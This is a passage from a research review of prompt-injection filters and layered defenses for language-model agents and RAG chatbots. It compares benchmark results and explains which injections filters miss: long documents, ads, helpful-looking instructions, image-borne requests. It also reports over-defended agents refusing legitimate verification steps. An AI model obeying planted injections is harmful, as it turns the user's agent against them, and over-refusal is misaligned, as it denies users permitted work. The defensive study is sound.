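| Medium | 40% | 55% | 12% |
| Hard | 100% | 28% | 35% |

PromptArmor's false positive rate also rose, from 0.7% on the easy tier to 12% on the hard one. DataSentinel's perfect result on the easy tier is unsurprising, because Wang and colleagues built the single-task tiers on DataSentinel's own benchmark. On the hard tier it did worse than a filter that flags everything, which would miss no attacks. This is probably because DataSentinel learned to treat any instruction in the text as a sign of attack, and inputs with several tasks contain legitimate instructions.

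The study's exact rates should be treated with caution because its figures conflict. A summary table lists DataSentinel as missing 66.7% of attacks across the whole benchmark, which can't be an average of the three tiers because it is higher than the miss rate on any of them. The same table lists DataSentinel's false positive rate on AgentDojo as 0.01%, yet it flagged everything on the hard tier, which is an extension of AgentDojo. The general finding that filters do worse on unfamiliar attacks is easier to trust because Akhi found the same with different data.

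Wang and colleagues' own filter, PromptSleuth, did best on their benchmark. Running on GPT-5 mini, it missed 0.07% of attacks and flagged 0.08% of harmless texts. With the faster GPT-4.1 mini, it missed almost as few attacks but flagged 14.5% of harmless texts, partly because it misclassified task-like passages in the data as injections. PromptSleuth looks for tasks unrelated to the application's purpose, and the benchmark suits it because the attacks typically add such tasks. On AgentDojo, the attacker's task can be similar to the user's, such as finding the most expensive hotel when the user wants the cheapest. The two versions missed 3.4% and 5.3% of attacks there.

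### LongPIBench

Most injection benchmarks use texts of tens to a few hundred tokens, while a research paper can exceed 10,000. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The benchmark, released in August 2026, has four tasks: reviewing a paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarizing an email thread and drafting a reply.

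For each task, GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic cases, building up the longer documents in stages to keep them coherent. The real-world sets are 100 rejected submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, résumés from a jobs site, code changes from GitHub and emails from the energy company Enron. The attacker wants a high rating for the paper, a "qualified" verdict on the candidate, approval of the code or a chosen link in the email summary. In the filter tests, the injected text is written to look as if it comes from someone with authority, such as the conference's organizers. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5.6 did what the attacker wanted 61% of the time under attack and 8% of the time without one.

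Three of the filters gave these results on the synthetic documents. Each cell shows the share of clean documents flagged, then the share of attacks missed:

| Task | DataSentinel | Attention Tracker | PIShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% / 0% | 43% / 3% | 0% / 34% |
| Résumé screening | 99% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 0% / 45% |
| Email summary | 77% / 14% | 43% / 21% | 0% / 85% |
| Code review | 54% / 0% | 23% / 19% | 0% / 13% |

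The original known-answer test and Fmops, a small trained classifier, flagged every clean document, and a classifier based on text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) missed every attack. The Fmops result is weak evidence about the effect of document length, because Fmops also flags nearly all harmless text in tests on short texts.

Results on the real-world documents were similar. DataSentinel flagged 63% to 100% of the clean documents. PIShield flagged none of them but missed 18% to 74% of the attacks. Attention Tracker flagged 17% to 53% of the clean documents and missed up to 50% of the attacks. With 100 documents per task, Liu and colleagues put the uncertainty at up to about 10 percentage points either way, so the gap between PIShield's 34% and 45% could be chance, but the gap between 13% and 85% is too large to be.

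PIShield flagged no clean document in any of the eight sets, which suggests that its threshold was too high for this material. A lower threshold might catch many more attacks with few false alarms, but we can't tell how many from error rates at a single threshold.

### The same filters on short texts

All four of LongPIBench's creators also worked on DataSentinel, and three of them worked on PIShield, so they are unlikely to have set up either filter badly. Both filters had done very well on short texts. Zou and colleagues tested several filters on four collections of short texts and on two of long reading passages, which makes it possible to compare lengths within one study:

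| Filter | Clean short texts flagged | Clean long texts flagged | Attacks missed in short texts | Attacks missed in long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 100% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 98–99% | 53–100% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 0–5% | 71–86% | 9–69% | 22–34% |
| PromptArmor | 0–4% | 1–3% | 28–93% | 46–57% |
| PIShield | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% |

Long texts made DataSentinel, Attention Tracker and TaskTracker raise false alarms on most clean inputs, but hardly affected PromptArmor and PIShield.

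Dilution is one possible cause. An injection of 100 tokens makes up a third of a 300-token text but only 0.5% of a 20,000-token document, so any signal that a filter averages over the whole text becomes much weaker, which would explain missed attacks. Dilution can also cause false alarms in filters that measure how closely a model sticks to its instruction. For example, a long document can draw attention away from the instruction that Attention Tracker monitors, even when the document is clean. DataSentinel may fail similarly because its detection model has to repeat a key after processing thousands of unrelated words. Liu and colleagues name dilution and the position of the injection as plausible causes but tested neither.

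Dilution doesn't easily explain PIShield's misses. Zou and colleagues trained it on texts of up to 10,000 words, and it missed at most 2% of the attacks in their long passages. Several other differences between the two studies could matter:

- Zou and colleagues inserted the same instruction three times in each long text, while LongPIBench apparently plants its attack in one place.
- Their attack was a plain instruction to give a wrong answer. LongPIBench's surrounds the instruction with praise and claims of authority, which may look less like an instruction to a classifier trained to detect instructions.
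- PIShield learned from encyclopedia passages and short task inputs, which resemble reading passages more than they resemble code, résumés or email threads.

No published test separates the effects of these differences from the effect of document length. A simple first step would be to run LongPIBench's attack on short extracts from the same documents.

A limited input window may also cause missed attacks, because a filter that cuts its input at 512 tokens can't detect an injection after that point. In LongPIBench's code reviews, attacks succeeded 87% of the time at the end of the code and 53% at the beginning, so such a filter may skip the part where injections are most dangerous. Truncation can't explain DataSentinel's false alarms, however, because a shortened document would be more like the short texts on which DataSentinel did well.

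Liu and colleagues ran one controlled test of document length, but they tested defenses that try to stop the attack from working rather than filters that only flag it. They kept the paper and the attack the same and varied how much of the paper the model saw. The defense closest to a filter combined DataSentinel, which flags the text, with PromptLocate, which finds the injection so that software can delete it. Attacks got through this system 13% of the time with only the abstract, 19% with two more sections and 45% with the full paper.

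The last figure is probably a mistake, because the study's full-paper results for all seven conditions match its averages over the four tasks, and it separately reports 56% for paper review with this system. With either figure, the defense did worse when given more text. DataSentinel detected every attacked paper in the filter test, so the weak point was probably PromptLocate, which has to find a short passage in a long document.

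### Splitting documents into segments

Liu and colleagues also tested the usual remedy, which is to check a document in segments and flag it if any segment looks like an attack. For most filters, smaller segments meant fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms. No filter had acceptably low rates of both errors at any of the segment sizes they tried.

False alarms add up across segments, but that doesn't fully explain DataSentinel's failure. If segments of a paper or résumé behaved like the short texts in Zou and colleagues' tests, and errors were independent, a 20-segment document would have a false positive rate of at most 18%. That is still too high for most uses, but far below DataSentinel's 99% to 100% on whole papers and résumés. Larger segments would also reduce the number of chances for error, yet no setting worked well. This suggests that segments of real working documents,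 whatever their length, are harder for the filter than the short texts in earlier benchmarks.

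## Filters inside agents that use tools

An agent reads new outside text every time it calls a tool. A filter that protects the agent therefore makes several decisions in each task, and one wrong decision can ruin the task. Results on the two main benchmarks for such agents, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, differ greatly in how much these errors seem to matter.

### False alarms over a whole task

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless tool results, and a task takes seven tool calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

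1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

At a false positive rate of 1% per tool result, the chance of at least one false positive during the task is about 7%. To keep that chance at 5%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.7%.

Checking more tool results increases the chance of a false alarm much more than the chance of detecting an attack. An attack is often in just one result, such as a single email, so the filter may get only one chance to catch it, but it could wrongly flag any of the harmless results.

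Real errors aren't fully independent, but the formula fits Liu's AgentDojo test, in which a filter that flagged 30% of harmless results would have blocked 69% of tasks. Li and colleagues report that the average AgentDojo task takes 3.49 steps. With one check per step, the formula gives 71% of tasks blocked.

Aborting a task when a filter flags a tool result can leave the task half finished, with a flight booked but no hotel. Discarding only the flagged result lets the agent continue, but if that result was an invoice, the agent can't pay it. *StepGuard* (2026) runs its guard model immediately before each tool call. A false alarm at that point blocks an action, but the agent keeps everything it has read.

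Correct alarms can also prevent the agent from completing the user's task. If an email contains both an attack and information the user needs, discarding it stops the attack but also removes that information. With a perfect detector used this way, an agent would have an ASR of zero but might complete almost none of the attacked tasks. Utility under attack reflects the effect of both correct and false alarms, while utility without an attack reflects only the effect of false alarms.

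### A detector on AgentDojo

AgentDojo records the tool calls needed to solve each task correctly and places the attack in their results, so an agent that does the task properly will read it. The standard attack is a fake message from the user asking the agent to do something else first.

The wording of this message strongly affects whether the attack succeeds. Against GPT-4o, Debenedetti and colleagues report an attack success rate of 57.7% for the standard message and 3.7% to 5.7% for three simpler ones. Position also affects success. Attacks near the end of a tool result succeeded up to 70% of the time, and a filter that reads only the first 512 tokens can miss them.

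The study's filter was ProtectAI's classifier, which aborted the agent at the first flag. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter reduced the attack success rate to about 8%. The study gives the rate without a defense as 57.7% in one table and 47.7% in others, probably because of a typing error. With either figure, the filter stopped at least 83% of the attacks that would have succeeded.

Adding the detector lowered the agent's utility under attack from 50.0% to 21.1%. Debenedetti and colleagues blame false positives, and their other results suggest that this is largely right. They report that attacks lowered utility by 15 to 20 points with every defense they tried, so the agent with the detector must have had a utility of roughly 36–41% when it was not under attack. The undefended agent completed 69.0% of tasks without an attack, so false positives alone lowered utility by about 30 points.

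On the same tasks, a tool restriction that inspects no outside text had an ASR similar to the detector's, at 7.5%, but a much higher utility under attack, at 56.3%. Before the agent reads anything from outside, it chooses the tools the task needs and loses access to the rest. An agent that only has to summarize emails, for example, can't send any.

AgentDojo's utility figures have a weakness that affects every defense. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a project page about defenses for tool-using agents, points out that some of the planted attacks overwrite information the task needs, so the agent can't finish even if it ignores the attack. The page adds that the automatic checks can fail to recognize that an agent has done what the user meant.

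### LlamaFirewall

Meta released LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source guardrails for agents, in April 2025. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LlamaFirewall* as a final layer of defense and say that Meta uses it in production. Two of its parts deal with prompt injection. Prompt Guard 2 classifies text from users and tools. AlignmentCheck, which its developers still call experimental, is a language model that judges the agent's behavior. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it compares the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with the user's original request, and LlamaFirewall stops the agent if they no longer match the request.

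Meta tested the system on AgentDojo with ten agent models. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives these results:

| Defense | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

Utility fell to 42.7% with both parts running, which the Daily Pac calls a modest drop. Prompt Guard 2 alone caused a minimal loss. These ASRs are averages over ten models, and the undefended average is far below GPT-4o's in Debenedetti and colleagues' test, so LlamaFirewall's 1.75% and the ProtectAI detector's 8% aren't directly comparable. LlamaFirewall stopped 90% of the attacks that succeeded without a defense, and the detector stopped at least 83%.

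*Cybersecurity for Agents* gives a lower ASR for Prompt Guard 2, 3.3%, in a comparison where ProtectAI's filter had 13.7%. The difference is probably due to the threshold. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports how many AgentDojo attacks each filter prevents at a 3% reduction in utility:

| Filter | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | 78.4% |
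| Prompt Guard 1 | 67.6% |
| ProtectAI | 22.2% |
| deepset's classifier | 13.5% |

Preventing 81.2% of attacks would lower an attack success rate of 17.6% to 3.3%, and preventing 22.2% would lower it to 13.7%, so both figures in the article match this table. The 7.5% result probably comes from a higher threshold. A higher threshold would catch fewer attacks and would explain the minimal loss of utility.

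The table also helps explain the conflicting results for ProtectAI's filter, which prevented at least 83% of otherwise successful attacks in one AgentDojo study and 22% in another. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't limit how often the filter could abort tasks, and the agent lost more than half its utility under attack. Meta limited the loss of utility to 3%, and the filter then offered little protection. The agent models differed too, but a filter that reduces utility this much to stop attacks can produce either result, depending on how much loss is allowed.

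### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they thought AgentDojo's tasks didn't test defenses hard enough. It has 60 user tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 560 attack cases. Its tasks average 7.1 steps and about three applications, compared with 3.49 steps and 1.38 applications in AgentDojo.

The main difference is that every AgentDyn task requires the agent to follow an instruction it finds along the way. A bank may refuse a large payment until the agent enters a code the bank has just emailed. A code repository may reject an upload with an instruction to download the latest version first. The agent can't plan these steps from the user's request, and it can't finish the task without them.

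AgentDyn also puts its attacks in more plausible places than AgentDojo does. AgentDojo puts one in the main text of the personal website of Dora, a character with no reason to attack anyone. A filter can't easily tell whether Dora or someone else wrote it. On web pages, AgentDyn puts attacks in advertising banners, which outsiders can buy.

The main results for three filters and three commercial agent models were:

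| Agent model | Filter | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| GPT-4o | ProtectAI | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| GPT-4o | PIGuard | 10.00% | 1.46% | 1.67% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt Guard 2 | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 51.67% | 56.95% | 20.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ProtectAI | 1.67% | 0.74% | 0.69% |
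| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 11.67% | 2.17% | 1.83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Guard 2 | 58.33% | 17.18% | 14.50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 60.00% | 55.43% | 11.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ProtectAI | 1.67% | 1.11% | 0.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PIGuard | 11.67% | 2.93% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompt Guard 2 | 56.67% | 27.69% | 8.20% |

With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed none of the 60 tasks with ProtectAI's filter and six with PIGuard. The very low attack success rates for these two filters are weak evidence that they stop attacks, because an agent that completes so few tasks can't do much for an attacker either. Poor installation probably doesn't explain PIGuard's result, since three of its four creators also worked on AgentDyn.

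Prompt Guard 2 barely reduced utility when there was no attack. GPT-4o's gain from 53.33% to 60.00% amounts to four tasks and is probably due to chance. But the filter stopped only 28% to 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against these three models, and utility under attack fell by half or more.

Li and colleagues attribute that fall to discarded information. When Prompt Guard 2 detects an attack, the system throws away the whole tool result, including whatever the user needed from it. GPT-4o's results in each group of tasks support this explanation:

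| Tasks | ASR, without and with Prompt Guard 2 | Utility under attack, without and with Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 25.0% → 9.4% | 48.9% → 6.1% |
| GitHub | 18.9% → 10.0% | 66.7% → 17.8% |
| Daily life | 69.5% → 62.0% | 51.0% → 38.5% |

Utility fell most where the filter stopped the largest share of attacks. In shopping tasks, it prevented 62% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but also 87% of the work that the agent would have completed under attack. In daily-life tasks, it prevented 11% of such attacks and 25% of the work. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent could therefore benefit from the filter detecting the attack.

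The tradeoff between security and utility is even worse for agents that already resist these attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 0.9% with no filter. Prompt Guard 2 lowered it to 0.7% but reduced utility under attack from 70.7% to 41.4%. For GPT-5 mini, the ASR fell from 0.4% to zero and utility under attack fell from 64.8% to 33.9%. Li and colleagues suspect that many newer models trained on this kind of attack, so these ASRs may understate the risk from unfamiliar attacks, but the loss of utility is a problem even if they do.

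Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to complete every task without asking. This instruction was necessary to test long tasks automatically, but it could affect both measures. A deployed agent that asks before making a payment might complete less work alone and carry out fewer attacks.

### Why AgentDojo and AgentDyn disagree

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool result. For most of the others, such as paying a bill from a named file, the user's request is enough to predict every step. Outside text in AgentDojo also rarely contains helpful instructions, so a defense can ignore every instruction in that text and lose little utility. The same policy makes every task in AgentDyn impossible.

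With the tool restriction that did well on AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed only 8.33% of AgentDyn tasks when there was no attack. The model had given up tools that looked unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential, such as access to the inbox where the bank's code arrived.

Longer tasks explain only part of the filters' failure. If the estimate of 36–41% above is right, ProtectAI's filter left GPT-4o with 52–59% of its normal utility on AgentDojo. Suppose each false alarm ends a task and the filter flags harmless results at the same rate in both benchmarks. Going from AgentDojo's 3.49 steps to AgentDyn's 7.1 would then reduce that share to 27–35%, and GPT-4o would still complete about 14–18% of AgentDyn's tasks. It completed none, so the filter must have flagged a larger share of AgentDyn's harmless results.

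Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms to helpful instructions. ProtectAI's filter has no information about the user's goal, so it can easily misclassify a request to enter a code as an attack. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a related weakness. Most guardrail models are trained on the text that enters and leaves an agent system, and little on the data that moves inside it.

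Formatting may be another reason. AgentDojo presents websites as plain text, while AgentDyn keeps the HTML. In Liu's test, PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless README passages, and far fewer once Liu removed the markup. If flags are independent and each one ends the task, PIGuard would have to flag about 21% of harmless results on AgentDyn, close to its rate on READMEs, to reduce GPT-4o's utility from 53.33% to 10.00%. Rerunning AgentDyn without the markup would show how much of the loss comes from instructions and how much from HTML, but Li and colleagues didn't try this.

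Neither benchmark gives a realistic estimate of how much a filter would reduce the work a typical agent completes. AgentDojo has too few helpful instructions, and AgentDyn deliberately includes at least one in every task. Li and colleagues argue that most instructions in real outside content are harmless. That seems right, but many ordinary tasks don't require the agent to follow any. The reduction would probably be smaller than AgentDyn suggests for an agent that summarizes news articles, but it could be nearly as large for one that shops online.

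Results for Prompt Guard 2 conflict more on security than on false alarms. The filter preserves the agent's utility on both benchmarks when there is no attack, but it prevents a much smaller share of attacks on AgentDyn than on the other. Both benchmarks use the same general style of attack message, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap. AgentDyn's longer and messier tool results might explain it, but the published figures don't isolate their effect.

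### RAISED and INFUSE

Newer results for Prompt Guard 2 agree closely with Li and colleagues'. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, tested it on both benchmarks with two open agent models, Google's Gemma 4 12B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 30B. Each cell shows the figure without the filter, then with it:

| Agent model | Benchmark | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
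|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | AgentDojo | 84.5% → 84.5% | 64.0% → 42.9% | 39.5% → 16.1% |
| Gemma | AgentDyn | 61.7% → 60.0% | 55.5% → 34.1% | 53.4% → 37.9% |
| Nemotron | AgentDojo | 48.5% → 49.5% | 39.9% → 35.2% | 11.7% → 5.7% |
| Nemotron | AgentDyn | 25.0% → 25.0% | 19.6% → 15.7% | 17.6% → 12.8% |

On AgentDyn, Prompt Guard 2 prevented 27% and 29% of the attacks that succeeded without it, very close to the 28–31% in Li and colleagues' study. On AgentDojo, it prevented 51% and 59%, close to the 57% implied by the Daily Pac's figures but well below the 81.2% in Meta's model card. Across different agent models and research teams, the filter thus stops somewhat more than half of the otherwise successful attacks on AgentDojo, unless the operator lowers the threshold, and less than a third of those on AgentDyn.

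The new results also confirm that Prompt Guard 2 rarely interferes with an agent that is not under attack. On five other sets of tool-use tasks, Gemma scored the same with and without the filter, and Nemotron's scores differed by at most 1.5 points.

A third benchmark in the study, InjecAgent, shows how narrow a range of attacks the filter detects. It simulates a single tool result containing an injection, in a basic and an enhanced version. With Nemotron as the agent, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the ASR from 33.7% to 0.2% on the enhanced attacks, but only from 26.7% to 24.7% on the basic ones. This is probably because the enhanced attacks explicitly tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, which Meta trained the filter to detect, while the basic attacks simply ask for something harmful.

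RAISED trains the agent model to behave as if the injection weren't there. Because it removes no text, it avoids the information loss caused by discarding tool results. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate against Gemma to 1.0% and raised utility under attack to 80.5%. Training can still cause over-defense. On AgentDyn, an earlier training method, SecAlign++, lowered Gemma's utility from 61.7% to 45.6% when there was no attack. Dhouib and colleagues found that agents trained this way sometimes stopped at a legitimate step, such as using a verification code, because the instruction came from a tool.

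*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. It gave them 40 tasks, such as fixing code and deploying software, and planted attacks in places such as files, file names and terminal output. Each time an agent read text that might contain an attack, a guard model judged whether the text was meant to override instructions. The system replaced any text the guard model flagged with a fixed notice.

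The guard models were Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which are mainly safety classifiers for chatbots. On average across five agent models, they reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 44.0% and 43.8% respectively, so each stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Adding explicit warnings to the agent's instructions and repeating them after every step reduced the rate to 14.3%.

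The result is consistent with AgentDyn's, but it is weaker evidence about injection filters. Neither guard model is mainly meant to detect injections, so a classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 might do better. Nguyen and colleagues also chose tasks where attacks succeeded unusually often without a defense. For four of the five agent models, they tested the warnings on only seven of the ten tasks, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the gap between the warnings and the guard models.

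GPT-4o mini, a language model, counted the successful attacks by judging from each agent's record whether the attack had influenced the agent. Three people also checked a sample that included extra cases on which AI judges had disagreed. GPT-4o mini missed 40% of the successes they identified, so the true ASRs could be higher, with and without a filter.

The software around the agent model also affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in their simple command-line setup and repeated them in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models. Only 22.4% succeeded again. An ASR measured in one setup can therefore be a poor guide to another, even when the model, task and attack stay the same. They ran this comparison without the guard models, so it doesn't show how well a filter would work in those tools.

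### Removing only the injection

Much of the harm Prompt Guard 2 does to an agent's performance under attack comes from discarding a whole tool result to remove one passage. Filters that delete only the injected passage, such as PromptArmor and DataFilter, could avoid this, but neither was among the ten defenses that Li and colleagues tested on AgentDyn.

Results elsewhere are mixed. PromptArmor missed about a third of attacks on the hard tier of Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which extends AgentDojo. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports very high detection and no false positives for a different filter, a sanitizer that cleans tool results before the agent reads them, although a handful of legitimate tasks failed because of what the sanitizer removed. It also warns that good results on existing benchmarks may not carry over to real use.

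AgentDyn would be a much harder test than AgentDojo for filters that delete injected instructions, because they would have to keep the bank's request for a code and remove an advertisement's request for a payment. DataFilter has an advantage because it receives the user's prompt along with the outside text. But the user might only ask the agent to pay a bill, without mentioning a code, so the filter would still have to infer that the bank's request is a normal part of paying.

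## How much of the protection comes from the filter

When an attack on a filtered system fails, the filter may have stopped it, the main model may have ignored it, or another layer, such as a check on the model's reply, may have caught it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the same in every case. Crediting the filter with the whole result can greatly overstate its usefulness, especially now that many models resist most published attacks by themselves.

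The filter's real contribution depends on how many dangerous attacks it catches, meaning attacks that the model would carry out if it received them:

ASR with the filter = ASR without it × (1 − share of dangerous attacks caught)

A filter that catches 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed lowers the attack success rate from 50% to 10% in one system and from 2% to 0.4% in another. Out of 1,000 attacks, it prevents 400 successes in the first system and only 16 in the second.

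A filter's detection rate covers all attacks, dangerous or not. If a filter flags 800 of 1,000 attacks, its effect depends on which 800 they are:

| Attacks the filter catches | ASR of a model that follows 50% of attacks | ASR of a model that follows 2% |
|---|---|---|
| The same share of dangerous and ignored attacks | 10% | 0.4% |
| Ignored attacks first | 20% | 2% |
| Dangerous attacks first | 0% | 0% |

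A filter that detects 80% of attacks can leave a model exactly as vulnerable as before if the model would have resisted those attacks anyway. This could easily happen, because the attacks that a filter recognizes most easily are probably the well-known ones that developers also train their models to ignore. A tester can check by sending the flagged attacks to the model without the filter and counting how many succeed.

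### One filter credited with 0%, 45% or 99%

In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how many of a filtered system's refusals came from the filter. They put WildGuard, a guardrail model that reads only text, in front of two open models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. When WildGuard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed refusal message and never consults the main model. The researchers counted the filter's blocks by looking for that exact message, and an AI judge counted refusals among the remaining replies. The filter's share is

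filter's blocks ÷ (filter's blocks + model's refusals)

Each test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The share depended on what the filter received:

| What the filter read | Filter's blocks | Model's refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless line of text, with the request in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
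| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

WildGuard can't read images, so it gave no protection against requests placed in them. The 41–45% and 99% results come from the same disguised attacks on the same models. The only difference is that, for the 99% result, the testers gave the filter the original, undisguised request, which a deployed filter would never receive. This lowered the attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%, and a reader who saw only the 1% would conclude that the filter was excellent.

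Testers could make this mistake by accident, because some test programs store the original and disguised requests side by side. Zhang and colleagues inspected the code of four other test programs and a benchmark. They found this risk in some of them, but no published result that the mistake had inflated.

The share of refusals also doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevented, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the same attacks without the filter. These are the results when the filter read what the attacker sent:

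| Model and type of disguise | Requests blocked | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, code | 28 of 100 | 57% | 48% |
| InternVL3-8B, formal logic | 30 of 100 | 39% | 25% |
| Pixtral-12B, code | 28 of 100 | 60% | 44% |
| Pixtral-12B, formal logic | 30 of 100 | 51% | 31% |

Altogether, the filter blocked 116 requests, but the number of harmful answers fell by only 59, so about half of the blocks apparently stopped requests that would have failed anyway. The estimate is rough because the models' answers vary between runs, and one of the four reductions was not statistically significant.

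A resistant model can also hide large differences between filters. When the requests were in images, InternVL3-8B refused so many that a text-only filter and an image-reading filter seemed almost equally good, with 91 and 100 refusals out of 100 requests. The text-only filter produced none of those 91 refusals, while the image-reading filter produced 99 of the 100. The difference was obvious with Pixtral-12B, which answers most such requests. Its attack success rate was 60% with no filter, 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, and 2% with the image-reading filter.

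These experiments used jailbreaks, not prompt injections, and only some of the findings carry over. The 99% result has no close counterpart in the main injection benchmarks because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the detector in those benchmarks reads the same text as the model. The 0% result does have a counterpart, since a filter that checks only the user's message contributes nothing against an attack in a retrieved web page, however low the system's ASR is. Counting refusals is also less useful for injections, because a model that resists one often just completes the user's task. An injection study therefore needs to compare the system with and without the filter.

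### Adding and removing layers

Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested three layers of defense for chatbots that look up documents before answering. They used seven models and 847 attacks planted in retrieved text. A filter compared each passage with known attacks and harmless passages, and looked for suspicious keywords. A structured prompt marked the documents as reference material and warned the model about injections. A final check examined the model's reply before the user received it.

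| Layers | ASR | False positive rate | Task performance retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and structured prompt | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Filter, structured prompt and reply check | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The filter accounts for half of the total reduction, 32.2 of 64.5 percentage points, but it was added first, when the most attacks were still succeeding. It stopped 44% of the attacks that succeeded with no defense. The reply check accounts for only 14.7 points, but it stopped 63% of the attacks that still succeeded against the other two layers. Ramakrishnan and Balaji added the layers in only one order, so their results don't show how much protection the complete system would lose without the filter.

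The models all date from 2023 and include GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Attacks on them often succeeded without defenses, so every layer had many attacks to stop. The same layers would prevent far fewer successful attacks in a system whose model already ignores most injections. The task-performance figures come partly from MMLU and HellaSwag, which test general knowledge and common sense, so the figures may understate the harm when the filter removes a document that the user needs.

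*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* gives a fuller comparison because it tests every combination of three layers. The input filter screens the user's message with patterns and a small classifier. The context layer labels each piece of text by source, tells the model which sources have priority, and scans retrieved documents for known attack phrases. The output check looks for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's assigned role. The test used 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries, and the results are averages over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B:

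| Layers | ASR | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input filter | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Context layer | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input filter and context layer | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input filter and output check | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Context layer and output check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

An operator would gain 27.2 points from the input filter if it were the only defense, but 11.1 if the other two layers were already in place. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each layer's contribution over every order in which an operator could add the layers. This gives the input filter 18.1 of the 60.1 points, the context layer 16.5 and the output check 25.5. The order matters proportionally even more in LlamaFirewall, where Prompt Guard 2 lowered the ASR by 10.1 points alone but by only 1.15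 when AlignmentCheck was already running.

The filter's share also depends on the mix of attacks. The input filter reads only the user's message, so it can stop the 184 direct injections but not the 100 attacks in retrieved documents. Its overall reduction of 27.2 points therefore implies a reduction of about 42 points on direct injections and none on indirect ones. The context layer's result combines the effects of source labels and a document filter, and the study doesn't test them separately.

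Some of the study's conclusions don't follow from its figures. The study defines the detection rate as 100% minus the attack success rate, which gives the undefended system a detection rate of 28.6% even though nothing in it detects attacks. Those attacks failed because the models didn't follow the injected instructions. The full system's 88.7% detection rate also includes attacks that failed this way.

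The layers' separate reductions in ASR add up to 79.6 points, while their combined reduction is 60.1, which contradicts the study's claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. The layers still seem to complement each other. If each had stopped the same share of successful attacks in combination as it did alone, the ASR would have been about 17%, but it was 11.3%.

The full system's false positive rate of 4.8% is probably wrong, or the thresholds changed between tests. The input filter alone blocks 5.1% of harmless queries, and later layers can't restore them. The researchers suggest that the context layer leaves fewer injections for the output check to handle, but that can't explain a lower rate on harmless queries.

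### Checks on the model's output

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues found that an output check was more reliable than an input filter or the model's own defenses. The study covers one kind of harm, secrets leaking from a system prompt. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

They put three invented credentials in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters turned off. An automated attacker then sent direct injections through the chat, 10 per round for up to 500 rounds, and revised them according to the replies. The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1 and ended a run when a defense reached 0.9:

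| Defense | Round in which the leak score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Input filter (patterns and a Gemini classifier) | 39 |
| Instructions not to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated order of priority for instructions | 247 |
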